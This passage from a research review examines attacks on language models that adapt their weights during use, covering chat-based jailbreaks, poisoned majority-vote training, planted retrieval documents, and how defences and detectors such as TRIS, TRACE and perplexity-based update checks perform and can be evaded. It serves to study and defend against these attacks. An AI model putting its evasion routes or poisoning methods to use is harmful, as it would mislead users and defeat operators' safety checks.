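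The bottom row gives the clearest evidence about the weights, because the attacker has no conversation to build on. With ten tries, the adapter raised the success rate from 5% to 35%. It had much less effect on other subjects. With one try and no history, a model using an adapter from one chat fulfilled 8% of the requests that chat had been building towards and 2.1% of the requests from other chats. The original model fulfilled 1%.

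Message order also mattered, mainly through the conversation rather than the updates. Shuffling the first eleven messages lowered attack success with and without updates, but updates still added 16 to 26 points in ten tries, about as much as in the original order.

### Attacks that training doesn't help

Two other published attacks lead up to a harmful request with messages that look harmless. Feng and colleagues ran each attack with and without updates. For one of them, ActorBreaker, the updates changed the success rate by at most 2.5 percentage points on any model.

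In the other attack, which uses analogies, updating the model's weights changed the success rate within ten tries by between −16 and +4 percentage points. Gemma-4-E4B fulfilled 64% of the requests with fixed weights and 48% with updates. The attack's messages repeat the same harmless instruction, and the model got better at predicting that instruction as it trained. The training seems to have taught the model the form of the messages without making the harmful answer more likely.

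These results change how the main finding looks for some models. The analogy attack uses the same 100 harmful requests, so we can compare the better of the two attacks on each model, with and without updates, in ten tries:

| Model | Better attack, no updates | Better attack, updates |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 67% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49% | 51% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 64% | 48% |

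An attacker who could choose between them would gain a lot from updates on the Qwen models and almost nothing on Llama, and would do worse with updates on Gemma. Updates give attackers another way to attack a model, but they don't necessarily make it easier to attack overall. The comparison covers only two attacks, and Feng and colleagues prepared all the messages in advance so they could send the same ones in both conditions. A real attacker would read each reply and adjust the next message, which might shift the results in either direction.

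### Learning from majority votes

Khattar and colleagues studied test-time reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for giving its most common answer. They trained five models on competition mathematics questions, then repeated the training with about six other prompts mixed in for every ten mathematics questions. Changes to each model accumulated over the whole run.

Training on mathematics alone had little effect on how often the models fulfilled harmful requests, except that Llama 3B's rate on one of the three sets of harmful prompts fell from 35% to 5%.

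The next table shows the rates before and after training on the mixed data. For the first three columns, the researchers added prompts from one of three collections of harmful requests and tested the model on other prompts from the same collection. For the last column, they added harmless instructions and tested the model on JailbreakV-28k.

| Model | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Llama artifacts | Harmless instructions |
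|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 27% → 5% | 41% → 3% | 74% → 0% | 27% → 38% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 22% → 10% | 36% → 2% | 82% → 94% | 22% → 25% |
| Llama 1B | 9% → 2% | 6% → 1% | 18% → 0% | 9% → 22% |
| Llama 3B | 5% → 1% | 35% → 16% | 8% → 0% | 4% → 20% |
| Llama 8B | 1% → 1% | 3% → 0% | 90% → 88% | 1% → 3% |

Training on harmful requests usually made the models safer. The rate fell in thirteen of the fifteen combinations, stayed the same in one and rose in one. Khattar and colleagues attribute this to the vote, which rewards and so strengthens whatever a model already tends to do, whether that is refusing harmful requests or fulfilling them.

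The explanation fits most of the table, but only one of the three cases where a model started out mostly harmful. Qwen 1.5B became more harmful as predicted, but Llama 8B hardly changed, and Qwen 0.5B went from 74% harmful to 0%.

Part of the reason may be how the system counts votes. It takes the last token of each reply as the answer, and refusals tend to end in the same few ways, whereas harmful replies end in many different ways. Suppose 47 of 64 replies are harmful but nearly all end in different tokens, while the other 17 are refusals that end in the same token. The refusals win the vote even though most replies were harmful. Khattar and colleagues attribute the fact that refusals grew stronger more easily than harmful behaviour to this difference. It could also explain the result for Qwen 0.5B, but not why the two other models went in different directions.

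A model can give fewer harmful answers because it is damaged rather than because it has learned to refuse. After training with harmful prompts, Llama 1B often gave the same stock reply to mathematics questions, saying that the answer was 0, and Llama 8B began many solutions with the same broken phrase. If the models also gave empty or broken replies to harmful requests, a safety judge could count those as safe. The study has no separate check for broken answers, so some of the apparent improvement in safety may come from damage to the model.

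The mathematics results support this concern. Training on mathematics alone raised Qwen 1.5B's accuracy from 24% to 38% and Llama 3B's from 22% to 32%. With harmful prompts mixed in, Qwen reached 32% to 36%, depending on the prompt collection, and Llama ended at 18% to 22%. Adding the prompts lowered final accuracy in all fifteen combinations, and in eight it ended below its starting level. Less mathematics training doesn't explain the loss, because Khattar and colleagues added training steps for the mixed data to keep the amount of mathematics the same.

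### Harmless instructions and combined questions

The last column of that table is the most relevant to an operator with no known attacker. After training on mathematics mixed with harmless instructions, all five models fulfilled more harmful requests, by an average of nine percentage points. Khattar and colleagues suggest that rewarding the models for following instructions made them more compliant in general, but they didn't test this directly. Their explanation is consistent with the earlier finding that fine-tuning on harmless instructions can weaken refusals, though the chat experiments found no such effect on average from harmless text.

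The difference could come from the amount of training. A chat includes at most eleven updates, while this training ran for 350 steps and covered each prompt about twenty times. The methods also reward different things, because the chat service trains on what the user wrote and majority voting trains on the model's own replies.

Khattar and colleagues also designed an attack for this kind of training. It combines a harmful request with a mathematics question in a single prompt, so that a reward for the mathematics can also strengthen the harmful part of the reply. Llama 8B's rate of harmful replies on JailbreakV-28k rose from about 1% to 45%, and its accuracy in mathematics fell to 3%. With a different set of harmful requests, the same model's rate rose for the first hundred steps and then returned to its original level. The attack's effect therefore depends on the requests and on when training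 stops.

These experiments are closer to a shared model that keeps learning from everyone's questions, where an attacker has time to build up an effect, than to a system that takes a few steps and then resets. They therefore provide little evidence about the second kind of system. The evidence about shared models is also limited, because the models tested had no more than 8 billion weights and all five started with accuracies of 24% or less in mathematics. Stronger models would probably agree on the right answer more often, which could make their mathematics harder to disrupt, but the experiments don't test this.

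### The missing test with planted documents

None of these studies, and apparently no other experiment published as of early December 2026, has planted documents in a store, let a system retrieve them for someone else's question, trained the model on them and measured the resulting answer.

The closest experiment to an attack on a model that adapts during use is by Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They used passages with key facts replaced by plausible false ones, such as the wrong person or place. For each passage, a model wrote a paraphrase and three questions with answers, and the researchers trained an adapter on these in advance. They then asked 900 questions about the altered facts.

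Models with the adapters gave the false answer more often than the original models. Putting the passage in the prompt had a stronger effect than the adapter, and combining the two had the strongest effect. The order was the same for all three models tested, which had between 1 and 7 billion weights.

Tang and colleagues count this as an advantage, because an operator usually wants a model to follow the documents it retrieves, but it is a weakness when an attacker has planted the document. A system that trains on a passage and also keeps it in the prompt may be easier to mislead than one that only reads it. Writing a paraphrase and questions could make this worse, because the system itself would restate the false claim in several ways, and varied wording helps models learn from training text.

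Adapters alone seem to be a weaker attack route. In another test, Tang and colleagues asked about news too recent to be in the models' training data. Qwen2.5-7B answered 16% of questions correctly without help, 20% with adapters, 70% with the passages in the prompt, and 77% with both. If the same holds for false facts, a planted page would do most of its damage when it is also in the prompt.

The experiment leaves out the conditions that set planted documents apart. The researchers supplied the altered passages directly, so no search had to find them and no legitimate pages competed with them. They also trained the adapters before anyone asked a question.

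### An experiment that would fill the gap

*Predict the Retrieval! Test time adaptation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TTARAG, an existing system suitable for attack experiments. For each question, TTARAG retrieves passages, splits each one near its beginning, and trains the model to predict the rest from the question and the opening words. The model then answers with the passages still in the prompt, and TTARAG restores the original weights before the next question.

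TTARAG raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 29.8% to 31.9% on 2,706 questions that people might look up on the web, and from 55.6% to 75.0% on 500 biomedical questions. It took 2.5 seconds to answer each web question, up from 0.4. Sun and colleagues didn't test planted passages, but TTARAG trains on only three passages per question, so one planted passage could supply a third of the training data.

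The test should start with harmless questions that have clear answers, such as the date of an event or the name of a software option. Researchers would write pages containing a false answer and add them to a large store without knowing exactly how users would word their questions. They would run every question in four ways: with no retrieved text, with the passages only in the prompt, with training only, and with both. They would also need to repeat each version with the original, clean store.

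The clean runs are necessary because training can cause mistakes without any planted text. Let F be the share of questions that get the planted false answer. The harm that training adds to reading is then

(F_both, planted − F_both, clean) − (F_prompt, planted − F_prompt, clean)

Suppose reading alone gives the false answer to 5% of the questions with a clean store and 40% with a planted one. Reading and training together give 4% and 55%. The planted pages add 35 points in the first case and 51 in the second, so training adds 16 points. (These numbers are invented.)

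The questions shouldn't be too easy to attack, because that would leave almost no room for training to raise the attack's success rate. PoisonedRAG already produced the attacker's answer for 97% of its questions on a model that only read the passages. Using fewer planted pages, or more genuine ones, would make the effect of training easier to see. To detect a rise in the success rate from 30% to 40%, a study would need about 350 questions in each condition, or fewer if it compares the two conditions' answers to each question. TTARAG has more than enough web questions for this.

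Experimenters could also use Feng and colleagues' method of swapping the training text, keeping the planted page in the prompt while the system trains on a corrected copy. If the false answer became just as common as when the system trained on the planted page, the false claim in the training text wouldn't be the cause.

The researchers should also record whether the search finds the page, how many training steps it receives, and how much those steps change the probabilities of the true and false answers. They could then trace a failed attack to the search, to the other passages or to the training itself. Checking for the exact false answer would avoid many of the errors that judges make with harmful content. Broken answers, and answers that give both the true and the false fact, would need separate counts.

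The store should also include some obscure subjects with only one or two genuine pages. Another version of the experiment should use Hardt and Sun's method, which trains on many more neighbours and leaves them out of the prompt. If the operator keeps the changes, the study should also test the model on unrelated questions to see whether the harm spreads.

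## Tests of defences

An operator can defend the system when text enters the store, when the search picks passages, just before or after the weights change, or when the model answers. Most published tests cover either models that read retrieved text without training on it or attempts to obtain harmful answers, so they give only indirect evidence about whether defences protect someone whose ordinary question leads the system to train on a planted page.

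### Controlling what enters the store

The simplest defence is to train only on text that someone has checked. At one minute per text, checking the 210 million texts in Hardt and Sun's store would take about 1,750 working years. A smaller store would take less time to check, but Hardt and Sun found that the average distance to the nearest neighbour kept falling as their store grew. A small store would therefore return text that was less relevant, especially on obscure subjects like the tide-gauge library.

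Keeping source records is a less demanding defence. If the store records each page's author, origin and last edit, the operator can exclude recently changed pages, limit how many training steps use pages from any one source, and trace which answers a planted page may have affected. The records don't show whether a page is true, and an attacker can wait until an edit is no longer recent.

Access limits keep outsiders from writing to a private store, but they can't protect the open web or stop an employee from uploading a file that contains someone else's planted text. The experiments on adapting models had no store of this kind, so they don't measure how much any of these controls would help.

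Hardt and Sun suggested that training on trusted text at the moment of use might counter poisoning, but they didn't test this. The closest evidence is an experiment in which Feng and colleagues trained on harmless text while the attacker's messages stayed in the chat. This avoided the extra risk from training but did nothing to repair the damage done by reading the messages.

That text wasn't chosen to correct anything, so the result doesn't rule out Hardt and Sun's idea. A direct test would start with a model that had learned a false claim and train it on accurate pages about the same question. By the first-order formula, this should help when the pages' gradients point in a similar direction to the gradient for the correct answer. A backdoor might be harder to remove, because ordinary pages wouldn't contain its trigger.

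### Making planted documents harder to retrieve

Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, developed two defences against irrelevant documents that an attacker has altered to match a question.

RAGPart relies on the fact that part of a legitimate document usually has an embedding similar to that of the whole. In one version, it cuts each document into five pieces, embeds them separately and averages the embeddings of every group of three, which gives ten embeddings per document. The system runs ten searches and keeps the documents that appear most often in the results.

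Suppose an attacker has altered two of the five pieces. Nine of the ten groups contain at least one altered piece, but only three contain both. If one altered piece is too diluted by the rest of its group to get the document retrieved, the document appears in only three searches and loses the vote. If the attacker alters three pieces, seven groups contain at least two of them, and the defence fails.

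RAGMask hides a few words at a time in each top-ranked document. If hiding them sharply lowers the document's similarity to the question, it deletes those words and ranks the document again.

The researchers tested both defences on Natural Questions and on FiQA, a set of financial questions. These are averages over four retrievers and, for the attacks, four ways of altering documents:

| Measure | No defence | RAGPart | RAGMask |
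|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions: planted document retrieved | 59% | 3% | 5% |
| Natural Questions: relevant document retrieved | 74% | 49% | 61% |
| FiQA: planted document retrieved | 65% | 3% | 3% |
| FiQA: relevant document retrieved | 59% | 39% | 44% |

The second and fourth rows come from tests without an attack. With RAGPart, the search failed on about a third of the questions for which it had previously found a relevant document, though Pathmanathan and colleagues call the loss of good results minimal. RAGMask caused fewer of these failures, probably because it deletes words from a document instead of replacing the document's whole embedding.

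RAGPart also needs more storage. Ten embeddings per text would expand Hardt and Sun's index from 810 gigabytes to about 8 terabytes. RAGMask doesn't enlarge the index, but it has to run the embedding model again for every group of words it hides.

Neither method can stop a false page that really is about the question. The paper's example is a document placing Mount Everest in Spain. A retriever will naturally return it when someone asks where Everest is. A wiki page that recommends "skip_bad" for damaged tide-gauge records also matches the programmer's question without any added words, so RAGMask has nothing to remove.

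### Filtering the documents that the search returns

*TRIS* describes a filter with up to three checks. The first embeds the retrieved documents with a second model, clusters them and keeps only the largest cluster. The second removes documents whose opening words nearly repeat the question. The third has a language model answer the question without any documents, then removes documents that clearly contradict its answer. By default, the system uses the third check only when the first two disagree.

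TrustRAG is an earlier defence that looks for suspiciously tight clusters of documents and can also compare documents with what the model already believes. The researchers behind TRIS tested both on 100 questions from each of three collections, with five planted texts per question and GPT-3.5 Turbo as the model. The cells show how often the model gave the attacker's answer, then how often it gave the correct one:

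| Defence | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% / 33% | 87% / 13% | 64% / 32% |
| TrustRAG | 2% / 74% | 11% / 57% | 20% / 60% |
| TRIS | 3% / 74% | 14% / 58% | 4% / 76% |

Without an attack or a defence, the model answered 76%, 74% and 82% of questions correctly. TRIS therefore restored most of the lost accuracy on two of the collections, but left a gap of 16 points on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document. The first two checks took about 12 milliseconds per question.

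Most of this protection came from the check for repeated questions, which by itself reduced the attack's success rate on Natural Questions to 4%. When the attacker paraphrased the question, that check caught almost nothing, and the attack succeeded 32% of the time. Running the third check on every question reduced that rate to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds.

TrustRAG performed about as well as TRIS against paraphrased attacks when its own comparison with the model's beliefs was switched on. The test used only 30 questions, which is too few to rank the two defences.

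TrustRAG can greatly reduce accuracy even when there is no attack. In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested it on NeoQA, a set of questions about invented events that a model can't already know about. TrustRAG removed 91% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29% to 6%. They also found that documents tailored to evade such filters misled two commercial models in more than half of attempts, averaged over seven defences.

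### Detecting suspicious agreement

Instead of removing individual documents, a system can raise an alarm about the whole set and answer without them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, built a detector called TRACE that looks for influential words shared by several documents. It measures the influence of each token as

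Influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ log p(y | x)‖

where the gradient is with respect to xᵢ, the token's embedding, and y is the phrase "Yes, the answer is:". A long gradient means that a small change to the token would have a large effect on the probability of that phrase.

In its balanced setting, TRACE finds the five most influential tokens in each of five documents and looks for words or phrases that appear among these tokens in at least four of the documents. It then repeats the calculation with each of these phrases in place of y. If the same words stand out in at least three documents, it raises an alarm.

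This setting detected 88% of poisoned sets and wrongly flagged 13% of ordinary ones, averaged over three models. A check took about one second with two of the models and nine with the third. The false alarm rate rose to 39% on 17 sets in which at least three honest documents supported the same answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that TRACE detects agreement but can't determine whether it is honest.

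TRACE is also poorly suited to finding a single planted page, because its first stage requires a phrase to stand out in four documents. On an obscure subject, an attacker may need only one page.

### Do these filters suit a system that trains?

These tests measured either a fixed model's output or the text a search returned. A filter can improve those results without removing much of the planted text that a system would train on.

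In the paraphrased attack on TRIS, the search on Natural Questions returned 50 texts, about five of them planted. The first two checks removed about 17 texts, but only about 2.5 of those were planted. The checks therefore also removed 14 or 15 texts that were not planted, roughly a third of all such texts. A system that took one training step on each remaining text would take 7.6% of its steps on planted text, compared with 10% without the checks.

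For the fixed model, the same checks reduced the attack's success from 45% to 32%. Training might benefit less, because the share of planted text fell only slightly. The outcome would still depend on which honest texts the filter kept. Removing forum posts that merely mentioned the library would do the model little harm, but removing the library's manual could give the planted page more influence than before.

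TRIS also depends on the number of passages retrieved. With only five, its clusters were unreliable, so attacks succeeded 85% to 93% of the time. It worked much better with ten or more. Its clustering therefore suits Hardt and Sun's method, which uses fifty neighbours, better than TTARAG, which trains on three passages.

Comparing documents with the model's existing beliefs is also a problem because operators adapt a model partly to supply knowledge it lacks. If the model already believes that the option is called "skip_bad", this check could remove the correct manual. If it has no firm belief, the check can't help. In a small test with ten questions about events after the model's training, TRIS's third check kept every document because it couldn't judge any of them. The first two checks still removed all the planted texts, but those texts repeated the questions directly.

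The check for repeated questions might also remove useful training data. A support page that opens with the programmer's exact question and then answers it correctly is an excellent training example, but it begins like a planted text.

A simpler filter, based on perplexity, could be more useful when a model trains on documents than when it only reads them. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that ordinary documents in Natural Questions had an average perplexity of 143, while nonsense strings optimised for the Contriever retriever raised the average to 989. Removing such strings before training would avoid large, pointless changes to the weights. But fluent attacks scored only 74 to 119, so the filter would rate them as more normal than ordinary documents.

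No single threshold would suit every store. The manual for a little-known library may be full of names that the model predicts poorly, and these may be what it needs to learn.

### Screening text before the update

A system can also examine each text just before training on it. Feng and colleagues applied Qwen3Guard, a model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, to their 100 attack chats. It flagged every chat before the final harmful request, at message 6.56 on average. Each chat would have ended at that point, but the service would usually have already trained on several earlier messages.

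The paper doesn't report how often the screen wrongly flags ordinary chats, although the 400 ordinary chats it used to test another defence could have provided this figure. The error rate per message would have to be very low to avoid interrupting many ordinary chats. If the screen wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages, independently of one another, it would interrupt about 10% of chats with eleven messages.

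An operator could reduce the harm from false alarms by skipping the training step on a flagged message and letting the conversation continue. This would probably remove most of the extra risk from training, but the message could still influence the model's replies in that chat.

The attack messages became openly harmful as each chat progressed, and nobody had rewritten them to evade the screen. A false claim about a software option is harder to detect, because the words "set skip_bad to true" are harmless in themselves.

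Khattar and colleagues tested a filter for test-time reinforcement learning. Their training questions were about mathematics, so the system gave no reward when the most common answer wasn't a number. The filter stopped harmful requests from changing the model's safety or its performance at mathematics when they appeared as separate prompts. It failed when an attacker combined a harmful request with a mathematics question, because the model could comply with both and still end its reply with a number.

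The evidence is limited to one success and two failures, on models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. The filter also depends on knowing what a valid answer looks like. It would block learning from any useful question with a written answer, including the programmer's question about damaged records.

In preliminary tests of a slightly changed version of such a filter, Khattar and colleagues gave all replies without a number the same empty label, so these replies could win the vote and earn a reward. As they added more harmful prompts, the models sometimes became more likely to refuse, but this varied between models and attacks. Withholding the reward from replies without a number avoids strengthening refusals in this way.

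### Checking the model after the update

Antonelli and colleagues designed a detector that doesn't inspect the training text. It measures whether training has made harmful replies more probable in general. The operator keeps a private set of harmful questions, each paired with the beginning of a cooperative reply. For question i, the detector calculates

Dᵢ = PPL_before(replyᵢ | questionᵢ) − PPL_after(replyᵢ | questionᵢ)

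where PPL is perplexity. A positive value means that the harmful reply has become easier for the model to predict. The detector combines the results for 100 questions into one score:

d = mean(D) / standard deviation(D)

The detector flags an update if d, the average fall in perplexity divided by the standard deviation, exceeds a threshold chosen for the model. The score therefore depends on how consistently perplexity falls, as well as how far. For Qwen3 8B, the threshold was 0.77. The detector would flag an update with an average fall of 6 and a standard deviation of 5, which scores 1.2, but would miss one with the same average and a standard deviation of 12, which scores 0.5.

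Antonelli and colleagues tested the detector on four models that trained for five steps on examples and then returned to their original weights. The team chose the thresholds on half of the updates and tested them on the other half. The detector caught every harmful update in the test half and wrongly flagged at most 2% of the harmless ones.

The test half had only about 50 harmful and 50 harmless updates for each model. Even with no errors in 50 cases, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. False alarms could also outnumber attacks in normal use. If one request in a thousand were an attack and the detector wrongly flagged 2% of the rest, there would be about 20 false alarms for each attack.

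The check needs little computation. With reset adaptation, the operator can calculate the "before" scores once and reuse them. If the 100 question-and-reply pairs average 50 tokens each, checking an 8-billion-weight model takes about 80 trillion operations, or 0.4 seconds on the hardware assumed in the earlier example. The original method also measures 100 mathematics questions for comparison, which would add to this.

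The detector relies on the attacker not knowing its questions. Antonelli and colleagues warn that an attacker who guessed them could probably train the model in a way that kept the score low, but they didn't test this. Their questions came from a public benchmark, so a real service would need its own.

### Why the detector failed on chats

Feng and colleagues tested the detector on Qwen3-8B in their chat service, which keeps an adapter until the conversation ends. They first compared the original model with the model just before the final request. They then scored each of the eleven updates separately and used the highest score.

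| What the detector compared | Threshold | Attack chats flagged | Ordinary chats flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and end of training | 0.770 | 0% | 0% |
| Each update, highest score | 0.770 | 80% | 81% |
| Each update, highest score | 1.153 | 9% | 4.5% |
| Each update, highest score | 1.363 | 0% | 0% |

The first method missed all 100 attack chats, including the 73 that obtained a harmful answer. No new threshold caught any of the attacks used for calibration, even when the researchers allowed false alarms on 10% of the ordinary calibration chats. More than a tenth of those ordinary chats must therefore have scored at least as high as every one of those attacks.

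Scoring each update separately also gave ordinary chats eleven chances to exceed the threshold. The defence flagged nearly everyone at a low threshold and nobody at a high one.

Feng and colleagues attribute the failure to the adapter's narrow effect, which was largely specific to the final request in its own chat. The adapter made some of the 100 reference replies more probable, but not consistently.

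Suppose perplexity falls by 20 on ten replies and by 1 on the other ninety. The average fall is 2.9 and the standard deviation is about 5.7, so the score is 0.51. With the same average fall and a standard deviation of 2, the score would be 1.45. The detector can therefore miss a large change that affects only a few subjects.

Persistence may not be the main cause. The training examples in the earlier test included the starts of cooperative replies, similar to the detector's reference replies, but the chat messages did not. To isolate the effect of persistence, researchers would have to test the same kind of training text with and without resets.

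More specific reference questions might help. After each update, the operator could test the model's replies on the subject of the chat instead of averaging over every kind of harm. The operator would have to guess where the conversation was heading, and ordinary discussion of a sensitive subject might cause more false alarms.

None of these versions would detect training on a false but harmless-looking fact. The probability of "skip_bad" could rise sharply without changing any of the model's replies to a set of harmful questions.

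### Resetting the weights and limiting the updates

Resetting the weights protects later requests but not the answer the model gives before the reset. Antonelli and colleagues' attacks succeeded even though their models reset every time.

Limiting the number of training steps could reduce the effect on that first answer. Antonelli and colleagues didn't test this as a defence, but they did repeat their attack with different numbers of steps. These are the success rates in ten tries for three models with LoRA adapters:

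| Training steps | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B | Llama3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2% | 4% |
| 1 | 84% | 0% | 10% |
| 2 | 100% | 8% | 28% |
| 5 | 100% | 78% | 94% |
| 10 | 100% | 60% | 86% |

A limit of one step would have prevented most of the damage to the two larger models but very little of the damage to Qwen3 8B. With better-tuned settings, an attack on the larger models might need fewer steps. A strict limit would also remove much of the benefit for a system like Hardt and Sun's.

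Skipping training on text that the model already predicts well is less promising. Feng and colleagues raised their service's threshold for training from 0 to 3, but this skipped at most 2% of the attacker's messages on any model. The attack's success rate changed by no more than four percentage points.

### Restoring refusals and checking answers

*HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) adds a small network that detects harmful requests after fine-tuning has weakened a model's refusals. The method first runs a set of prompts through the fine-tuned model and averages its internal values at each layer. A hypernetwork uses these averages to generate the small network's weights in one pass. For each new request, the small network takes the model's internal values and outputs a score between 0 and 1. If the score is too high, the system refuses, and otherwise the fine-tuned model answers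 normally.

The hypernetwork was trained on versions of Qwen2-7B and Llama-3-8B fine-tuned for 18 tasks and tested on versions fine-tuned for four others. This was repeated with three different choices of test tasks. Harmful responses fell from 19–31% to below 1% on every test model. Accuracy on ordinary tasks stayed within 1% of its previous level on average, which suggests that the hypernetwork seldom made the models refuse those tasks by mistake.

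These models had finished fine-tuning before anyone used them. With per-request adaptation, the system would have to run the preparatory prompts through every newly adapted model, or reuse a small network made for the original. Reuse would take less computation, but the network might not reflect how the latest update had changed the model. Aliev and colleagues also choose the preparatory prompts to match the fine-tuning task, and a single unusual request may not fit any task for which prompts have been prepared.

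The small network adds 3% to 4% to the number of weights, which is reasonable for a service that often receives harmful requests. It does not protect the tide-gauge programmer, whose harmless question would go straight to the adapted model.

Checking the answer is more direct and works however the model came to produce it. Feng and colleagues compared several possible judges with human labels on 200 replies from models with fixed and changing weights. The results included these:

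| Judge | Agreement with people | Harmful replies missed | Harmless replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 96% | 0 | 8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89.5% | 1 | 20 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 87% | 0 | 26 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 67% | 46 | 20 |

The choice of judge matters. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is a general-purpose model, while the other three are designed for safety checks. All 200 replies answered harmful requests, so the last column doesn't measure how often these judges would block answers to ordinary questions. The researchers wanted a reliable way to score attacks, but a live service would also have to consider the delay before the user sees an answer.

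False facts need a different check. The system could generate one answer with the original weights and another with the adapted ones, then look for a source whenever the two differed. For the programmer, a difference between "on_error" and "skip_bad" would be a useful warning. This check would roughly double the computation needed to write the answer. It would also flag every case in which adaptation had corrected a mistake, and miss any error that appeared in both answers.

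### Training models to ignore planted commands

Developers can also train a model to resist commands hidden in retrieved text. SecPO, described earlier, teaches a model to respond to a page containing a planted command as the original model would respond to the same page without it. This training is most relevant to systems such as TTARAG that keep the retrieved passages in the prompt while the adapted model answers.

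Resistance to planted commands doesn't protect against false claims, because they contain no command to ignore. It also depends on weights that adaptation may change. A few training steps can weaken a model's refusals, so they might weaken this resistance too. An operator could measure any weakening by giving the same pages with planted commands to the original model and to copies adapted on ordinary neighbours, then comparing how often each followed the commands.
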